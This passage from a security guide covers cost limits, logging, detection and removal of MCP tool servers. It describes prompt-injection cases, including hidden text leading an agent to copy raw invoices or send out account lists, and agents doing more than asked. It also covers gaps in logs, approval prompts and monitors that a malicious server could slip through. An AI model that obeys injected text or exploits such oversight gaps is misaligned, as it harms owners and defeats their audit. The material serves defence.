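A server with user privileges could fill the disk or take up all the processor time anyway, so a flaw that lets it freeze the application adds little risk. This argument is weaker for a sandboxed server, whose only way to harm the owner may be to use up the assistant's budget. Administrators who follow only security advisories will miss such flaws, so they also need to watch the libraries' issue lists.

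The rule also covers only the project's own code. Whether a server can run up a large bill with a model provider depends mainly on the limits in the assistant application.

### Limits and how they fail

| Limit | What it restricts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen tools only | Definitions | A permitted tool can still return long results or prompt more calls |
| Loading definitions on demand | Definitions that the model doesn't need | The model makes extra calls to find tools, and may miss the right one |
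| Cap on tool calls | The length of a chain | Each call can still involve a lot of text, and long legitimate tasks stop early |
| Cap on tokens | The total amount of text | A task can stop just before it finishes |
| Time limit | Waiting | A fast model can use millions of tokens within the limit |
| Spending limit at the provider | The bill | All other work on the same account or key stops too |

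Choosing which tools to load is the simplest measure. An owner who uses GitHub only to read issues might need five of its 93 tools, which would cut the definitions from 55,000 tokens to about 3,000 if the five are of average size. The owner has to choose them in the application, because if the server merely refuses to run the other tools, their definitions still take up context.

Loading on demand is possible because MCP doesn't specify how much of a definition or result the application has to show the model, as *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) collects reports of 85 to 160 times fewer tokens, and *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gives an average saving of 96% on simple tasks. These savings are largest when many tools are connected and the model needs only one or two. For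 the notes server, which has only three tools, the extra search could use more tokens than loading on demand saves. Loading on demand also doesn't shorten long results.

Caps on calls and tokens limit the damage from an attack but don't prevent it. In Zhou's tests, most attacks still succeeded under tight caps because the chains of calls grew to fill the cap. Caps also interrupt legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues gave an assistant 24 long tasks with a fixed limit of $0.10 each, and it completed 13. When the application could approve more spending after checking that the task had advanced, the assistant completed 22. Such checks are probably easier in an experiment with known answers than in ordinary use.

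If an application silently cuts off a result at the cap, the model may answer from half a note. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes a defence in which the application suspends the run and records the reason, and retrying or restarting a step does not give it a new allowance. Administrators should look for the same behaviour in the products they use, because a cap that resets with each retry does not limit a loop.

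Another option is to shorten old results. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two providers on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. The assistant completed only 2 tasks with each provider when they deleted the old results, but 10 and 11 when they replaced them with short summaries of the facts. In separate tests with padded results, keeping the full text cost 21% to 36% more on average than deleting or summarising it.

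Time limits are the least useful for controlling cost. In Lee's experiment, GLM-4.6 used an average of 33.8 million tokens in about 15 minutes, so a half-hour limit would not have stopped a typical run. DeepSeek-V3.2 took longer, at 26 minutes, but used only 1.5 million tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also scanned 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and connection software, and found code for any of the four safeguards they recommend (limits on tokens, growth, calls and spending) in only 71. The lack of safeguards is less serious because these limits belong in the assistant application, but an owner can't expect the server to supply them.

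### A budget for the notes server

A typical question to the notes server takes one search, one or two notes and an answer, so a limit of ten tool calls per question leaves plenty of room. If the application can also limit each result to 5,000 tokens and each model reply to 2,000, the owner can work out the worst case. Ten tool calls, one at a time, mean eleven model calls:

- results: 5,000 × (11 × 10 / 2) = 275,000 input tokens, or $2.20;
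- replies: 2,000 × 11 = 22,000 output tokens, or $0.88;
- definitions: 600 × 11 = 6,600 input tokens, or $0.05.

At Fable 5.2's uncached prices, a malicious notes server could therefore add at most about $3.13 to the cost of one question, not counting the cost of resending the model's earlier replies and the application's own instructions. A single very long note could cost more than that if results were not limited, as could Zhou's number lists if replies were not limited.

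If an application lacks any of the three settings, the owner can set a monthly spending limit with the model provider, preferably on an API key that nothing else uses. For an assistant that runs overnight, the limit should be an amount the owner can accept losing, since nobody will be there to notice if the assistant gets stuck in a loop.

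## Finding out what a server did, and removing it

The limits covered so far restrict what the notes server may do. To find out what it did, the owner has to compare records that several programs and companies keep for their own purposes.

Suppose the owner types "Get my new notes" at 10:42. The model calls `sync_notes`, and the server downloads three notes into the folder. The server's code then reads an older note, `tax.md`, and uploads it to the notes service as a public page, which nobody asked for. The sandbox doesn't stop this, because the server is allowed to read the notes folder and connect to api.notes.example. The owner's API key has full access, so the service accepts the upload. Six records cover these few seconds of activity.

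| Record | What it contains about the sync | Does it reveal the upload? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's screen | The tool's name and the model's answer | No |
| The application's log | The call, its inputs and sometimes its result | No |
| The server's error output | Whatever the author's code prints | Only if the code prints it |
| Process and file telemetry | The program, its parent process and the files it opened | It shows that the server read `tax.md`, but not why |
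| Network records | A connection to api.notes.example and the amount of data | Perhaps, if the amount sent is unusual |
| The notes service's log | Three downloads and one upload with the owner's key | Yes, if the service logs uploads |

### The assistant's screen and the application's log

If the application asks before the call, the prompt shows only the name `sync_notes`, because the tool takes no inputs, so the owner has nothing to check. In VS Code's per-server sandbox, the prompt doesn't appear. Afterwards the assistant answers, "I've downloaded three new notes." The model took that from the server's result, which the server's author controls. Microsoft advises people to review a tool's actual inputs and not only the agent's explanation. That works well for a shell command, where the input is the whole action, but what `sync_notes` does is determined by the server's code.

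Claude Desktop keeps log files in `~/Library/Logs/Claude` on a Mac and `%APPDATA%\Claude\logs` on Windows. According to Model Context Protocol, they cover connections, configuration problems, errors and message exchanges. Claude Code can produce a more structured log through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting logs and measurements, but only after somebody turns it on. A user can do that in `~/.claude/settings.json`:

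```json
{
  "env": {
    "CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY": "1",
    "OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER": "otlp",
    "OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_PROTOCOL": "http/protobuf",
    "OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_ENDPOINT": "http://localhost:4318",
    "OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS": "1"
  }
}
```

The address belongs to a collector, a separate program that receives and stores the records. A shortened record of the sync might then read:

```json
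{
  "event.name": "tool_result",
  "event.timestamp": "2026-12-04T10:42:09Z",
  "prompt.id": "5f0c...",
  "user.email": "sam@example.com",
  "decision_source": "config",
  "tool_parameters": "{\"mcp_server_name\":\"notes\",\"mcp_tool_name\":\"sync_notes\"}",
  "tool_input": "{}",
  "success": "true",
  "tool_result_size_bytes": "24"
}
```

The `prompt.id` is the same for everything that one user request triggers, so the owner can trace the call back to "Get my new notes". The value `config` means Claude Code allowed the call without asking, because of a saved permission, a company policy or the current permission mode. The record doesn't include which of these applied.

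The last line of the settings, `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`, matters most. Without it, Claude Code replaces the name of a tool from a user-added server with `mcp_tool` and leaves out the inputs, so an administrator learns only that some MCP tool ran. Even with the setting on, Claude Code shortens any input value over 512 characters. Recording the text of a tool's result requires another setting and a tracing feature that is still in beta.

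### The server's error output and the end of MCP's own logging

The notes server might print `sync finished: 3 new notes` to standard error during the sync. Claude Desktop captures this output, but other applications may ignore it, and the text has no fixed format. The log is often the quickest way to find out why an honest author's sync failed, but it is poor evidence about a dishonest author, who has no reason to log the upload.

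MCP also had its own logging feature, which let servers send log messages to the application. The project deprecated it in July 2026, along with roots and sampling. Van Gent argued that standard error and OpenTelemetry already did the job better and that the feature complicated every application and server. The project can remove it, like sampling, on or after 28 July 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Until then, a server on the new version may send these messages only when the application requests them, so their absence is weak evidence about what the server did.

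OpenTelemetry provides a way to match records from different programs. The application can put a trace ID, a long random number, in the `traceparent` field of a request's `_meta`. If the server records the same number, the owner can match the two sets of records without guessing from the times. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol documents this convention, but it works only if both the application and the server support it.

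Claude Code doesn't pass its own OpenTelemetry settings on to the servers it starts, so the owner has to configure the notes server separately. The server also has to reach the collector, but the VS Code sandbox permits only api.notes.example. In Cowork, a mode of Claude's desktop app that works inside a virtual machine, the network rules silently drop the records unless an administrator has allowed the collector's domain, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. Because network limits can cut off a log without any error, administrators should send a test record after every change to the network rules.

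### Process, file and network records

The operating system can report which programs start, which files they open and which connections they make. An ordinary laptop doesn't keep a full history of this, so the owner usually has to watch while the server runs. On a Mac, `sudo fs_usage -w -f filesys node` prints the file activity of every Node process. On Windows, Microsoft's free Process Monitor does the same for any program. Many companies install endpoint security software, which keeps part of the history.

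During the sync, the output would include Node opening `tax.md` and writing three new files, but not the owner's request or the tool call. The read is not suspicious in itself, because a notes server may open every note in the folder when it searches. An attempt by the same process to open the SSH key would be a clear warning. Endpoint software has the same difficulty with ordinary-looking activity. Help Net Security reported that it missed the deprecated servers Glow Labs studied partly because the only activity it detected was a trusted Node process installing a public package.

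File telemetry is less useful with Docker Desktop, because tools on the Mac will probably attribute activity inside its virtual machine to Docker rather than to the notes server. An owner who chose the Docker entry for its stronger limits gets less detail about what the server did.

A company's network monitor records only traffic that leaves the laptop. The tool call and its result travel over stdio, so they never reach the monitor as MCP messages. Their text does leave the laptop in the application's requests to the model provider, but encryption normally hides it. For the sync, the monitor records a connection to api.notes.example, its time and the amount of data sent in each direction. The three downloads and the upload may share a single encrypted connection.

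Remote servers are easier to monitor than local ones. Over HTTP, the application copies details such as the method and the tool's name into the request's headers, so a program along the way can inspect them without reading the whole message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Stdio has no headers, so a company that runs a proxy able to read encrypted traffic could log tool names for remote servers but not for local ones.

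The NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that permits only specific web addresses and access methods. For the notes server, a rule that allowed only download requests would block the upload and leave a record of the attempt. To apply the rule, the proxy must be able to read the requests, either by decrypting them or by acting as the broker described earlier.

### The notes service's log

The notes service receives the requests, so its log could be the most informative of the six. It might contain:

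```
10:42:06  GET   /notes?since=2026-12-01   key: sam-laptop   203.0.113.24
10:42:08  POST  /notes/tax.md/publish     key: sam-laptop   203.0.113.24
```

The second line records the upload, with the key the server used and the laptop's internet address, but nothing about the assistant, the tool or the owner's request. Services vary in how much they log, how long they keep it and whether customers can see it, so the owner should check this before choosing a server that can change anything in an account. If a script on the laptop uses the same key, the owner can't tell from the log whether the script or the server made a change. Giving the server its own key, with a recognisable name, solves this and is free.

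### Why an upload can have four explanations

Suppose now that an update had given the notes server a fourth tool, `share_note`, for publishing a note. The service's log would contain the same line in each of these cases:

| What caused the upload | What the application's log would contain |
|---|---|
| The owner asked the assistant to publish the note | The request, then a call to `share_note` |
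| Hidden text in another note led the model to publish it | An unrelated request, then `read_note`, then `share_note` |
| The server's code published it during a sync | A call to `sync_notes` |
| The server's code published it on its own | No call at that time |

A request passes from the owner to the model, then to the application, then to the server's code. Each record covers only part of this chain, and the upload is usually in a different record from the steps that would explain it.

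Every record also attributes the action to the owner. The process runs under the owner's account, the service receives the owner's key, and Claude Code's log normally contains the developer's own identity because, as Anthropic explains, Claude Code doesn't act under a separate service account. In a company, an investigator would therefore start with Sam, who may only have asked for new notes. The separate agent account in Microsoft's Windows preview would at least help distinguish a contained server's processes from the user's own.

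The fourth case is the hardest to notice because it involves no tool call and leaves nothing in the application's log that would prompt anyone to look.

### What an approval in the log is worth

A log may also include who approved a call, but published figures suggest that the recorded approval is often not good evidence that the owner agreed to it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so users would approve most of them even if they read each one carefully. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at one command in a long series.

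Anthropic also ran a controlled test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, in each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making that check the default, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. The prompts were also for Claude Code's commands, not specifically for MCP calls. Even so, the testers refused so few of the commands that these differences probably don't change the conclusion.

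Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better prompts would help. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, and saw one of four kinds of prompt:

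| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

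More information clearly helped, but the study was too small to show that the summary helped more than the plain history. These volunteers caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, probably because half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe and judging them was their only job. An owner who is busy with other work is more like Anthropic's testers.

Real prompts tend to resemble the top rows of the table. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files.

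Many users also stop answering prompts. Anthropic says that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. It planned to make the automatic check the default in most Claude apps for individual and Team subscribers from late October 2026, so fewer logs will contain a person's decision.

An "accept" in a log is evidence only that somebody clicked, or that a rule or a model allowed the call. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Its participants also described agents that did more than asked without crossing any permission boundary, which would not show up in approval records.

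### How far a complete log of calls goes

Tool servers are arguably easier to audit than ordinary programs. A downloaded notes program doesn't normally report which searches it ran or why. An assistant application can log every tool call with its inputs, the user, the time and the request that led to it, in the same format for every server. A company can collect these records centrally and search them.

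A gateway, a program that sits between assistants and several servers, can record tool calls without relying on each application's log. Docker's *MCP gateway* gives the agent a single connection for all its servers. Docker says these calls can appear in logs, audit logs and approval prompts, and administrators can write separate policies for the gateway's own tools and for the servers' tools.

Such a log works well when the model misbehaves. In the earlier example of the GitHub server, a stranger's text led the model to read a private repository and publish its contents. Every step was a tool call, so a full log would contain the names of the private and public repositories and at least the beginning of the published text. It would also distinguish between the first two causes in the table of explanations above.

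If the server's own code misbehaved, the gateway's log would be accurate but leave out the harm. It would record that `sync_notes` ran with no inputs and returned "Downloaded 3 notes." Docker warns that local stdio servers run on the host, outside the agent's sandbox, and can use the host's files and network. The gateway handles the server's messages, and the server doesn't have to send one when it opens a file. Microsoft similarly tells users not to treat a custom hook as a complete audit trail.

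The application's log of calls is much more useful when compared with the notes service's log. If the service recorded an upload that no call in the application's log could have caused, the owner has reason to suspect the server or a stolen key.

The NSA found that MCP leaves audit requirements to developers and that many implementations log nothing or only minimal details. It advises organisations to log every tool and model call with the exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. It also advises sending these records to their existing security monitoring. The NSA describes MCP-aware proxies as limited and still maturing, and urges caution with sensitive data.

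The caution applies to any detailed log. A log of the notes server's calls contains the owner's search words, and a log of its results contains the notes themselves. Anthropic recommends recording tool details only if the organisation has approved the collector for such content. Keeping everything for ever isn't sensible either, but short retention can delete evidence before the owner needs it. By default, Claude Code deletes session transcripts after 30 days, so an owner who discovers the public tax note two months later will no longer have the conversation.

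### Joining model traffic to system calls

Researchers have tried to close the gap by recording both sides at once. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a Linux tool that uses eBPF, a feature for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. It works in four steps:

1. One eBPF program attaches to the encryption library that the assistant uses, and copies the model's requests and replies in readable form.
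2. Another records system calls, such as starting a program, opening a file or making a connection, from the assistant and every process descended from it.
3. AgentSight links the two by family tree, by time (within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply) and by matching text, such as a file name that appears in both.
4. A second language model reads the combined record and reports anything inconsistent with the task.

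The researchers tested AgentSight with Claude Code on an Ubuntu server, running each of three tasks three times with and without the tool. It added 3.4% to the time for exploring a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, or 2.9% on average. In a security test, a project's README sent the assistant to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the assistant then read the system's list of user accounts and sent it away. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model flagged the sequence as an attack.

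This is one successful detection, with no figures for false alarms, and none of the reported tests included an MCP server. The design should still suit a local one. The notes server is a child process of the assistant application, so AgentSight would record its file and network activity, and the read of `tax.md` would appear close in time to the model's `sync_notes` call. AgentSight would also record activity hours after the last reply, but there would be no reply to match it to. It stores the owner's conversations in readable form, so the record needs protection.

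This is too elaborate for most laptop owners, but a person can do the same matching by hand if the records share enough details.

### Fields for a useful log record

These fields combine the NSA's advice with the ones in Anthropic's logs, and add a few that make matching possible.

| Field | Example for the sync | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Time, with time zone | 2026-12-04T10:42:09Z | Matches other records |
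| Prompt ID and call ID | `5f0c...`, `toolu_01...` | Link the call to a request |
| Trace ID | `4bf92f...` | Links the call to the server's own records |
| User and device | sam@example.com, Sam's laptop | Identifies the account |
| Server name, version and launch command | notes, 1.4.2, `node ...` | Shows which code ran |
| Server's process ID | 48213 | Links the call to file and network telemetry |
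| Tool and exact inputs | `sync_notes`, `{}` | Shows what the model asked for |
| Decision and its source | Accepted by a saved rule | Separates a click from an automatic approval |
| Result's status, size and hash | Success, 24 bytes, `9c1e...` | Lets somebody check a saved copy of the result |
| Name of the credential, never its value | `sam-laptop` | Matches the service's log |

The version and the process ID are the fields most likely to be missing, and Anthropic's description of a tool result in Claude Code lists neither. The owner can get the version from the written list of installed servers and the process ID from the operating system while the server runs. A hash hides a long note better than a short message, because anyone who guesses a message such as "Downloaded 3 notes" can confirm the guess by computing the same hash.

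### Removing the server

An owner who only wants to retire the notes server can remove it in a few minutes. If the owner suspects it did something harmful, the first step is to copy the logs and the server's folder to another disk, because removal destroys evidence. Microsoft also advises checking which actions finished and which the assistant only proposed, since stopping a request doesn't undo completed actions.

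To stop the server, its owner should quit every assistant application that lists it. Killing the process is not enough, because under the Model Context Protocol an application should restart a server that exits unexpectedly. Closing Claude Desktop's window doesn't quit the app. Once the applications have quit, on a Mac, `pgrep -fl notes-search` should print nothing, and `docker ps` should list no container from the notes image.

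**Delete every configuration entry.** The same server may be in several applications' files, and any one of them can start it again. These commands find most of the places on a Mac:

```
grep -rl "notes-search" ~/.claude.json ~/.cursor ~/.codeium ~/.codex ~/.copilot \
  "$HOME/Library/Application Support/Claude" \
  "$HOME/Library/Application Support/Code/User" 2>/dev/null
find ~ -name "*mcp.json" -not -path "*/node_modules/*" 2>/dev/null
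```

The first command may also list old logs. The second finds the files inside project folders, which the owner has to open and read. A malicious server may have added an entry under a different name, as the SANDWORM_MODE worm did, so every entry is worth reading, not only the matches. Companies need to run a similar search on each machine. The NSA recommends scanning networks for unauthorised MCP servers, but these scans miss stdio servers, which don't use a network port.

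Gateways keep their own lists of servers. Removing a server's registration from Docker's gateway doesn't delete any secrets stored for the server's request headers, so the owner has to delete those with a separate command. If a running sandbox lets agents find servers themselves, the agent can reattach a server that was detached, unless the owner removes its registration.

**Look for what it left behind.**

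| Leftover | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The installed package | `~/mcp-notes` |
| A package runner's stored copy | `~/.npm/_npx` for `npx`; `uv cache clean` clears the store for `uvx` |
| A Docker image | `docker image rm notes-search:1.4.2` deletes it |
| A key in the keychain | `security delete-generic-password -s notes-api -a sam` deletes it |
| Saved approvals | The permission settings of each assistant application |
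| Programs that start by themselves | Login Items, `~/Library/LaunchAgents`, `crontab -l` and `.zshrc` |
| Text that a model could read again | Old conversations and the notes themselves |

Some applications store saved approvals under the server's name, so a different server with the same name could inherit them. Old conversations still contain the server's descriptions and results, and Li and Gao found that some applications still carry out calls to tools that no longer exist. Starting a new conversation avoids both the old text and the old tools.

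The earlier limits make this search much shorter. A server that ran in the VS Code sandbox could write only to the notes folder and any temporary files the sandbox allows. If a server that ran without a sandbox turns out to be malicious, the owner can't be sure of finding every change, so the safest course is to reinstall the operating system and restore files from a backup made before the server was installed.

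**The owner has to replace every key the server could reach.** This means revoking each key at the service that issued it, because deleting it from the laptop or resetting the assistant's approvals doesn't stop anyone who has a copy. The owner has to stop the server's process first so that it can't read the new keys.

| How the server ran | What to replace if the owner suspects theft |
|---|---|
| The original `npx` entry | The notes key, the SSH key, the cloud login, the keys in other assistants' files and any passwords saved in the keychain or browser |
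| The VS Code sandbox with the longer list of closed files | The notes key, and any key in a file that the rules left readable |
| Docker with no network and no key | Nothing, unless the notes contain passwords |

The owner also has to remove the old SSH public key from every machine that accepts it. To invalidate the browser's cookies, the owner signs out of all sessions on each important website, because changing a password doesn't always end existing sessions. If the server was honest and the owner no longer needs it, revoking the notes key is enough.

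If the notes service logs failed attempts to use a revoked key, as some services do, the owner should check that log again after a few weeks. An attempt with the old `sam-laptop` key would mean that a copy still exists, either in a script the owner forgot about or with someone else.
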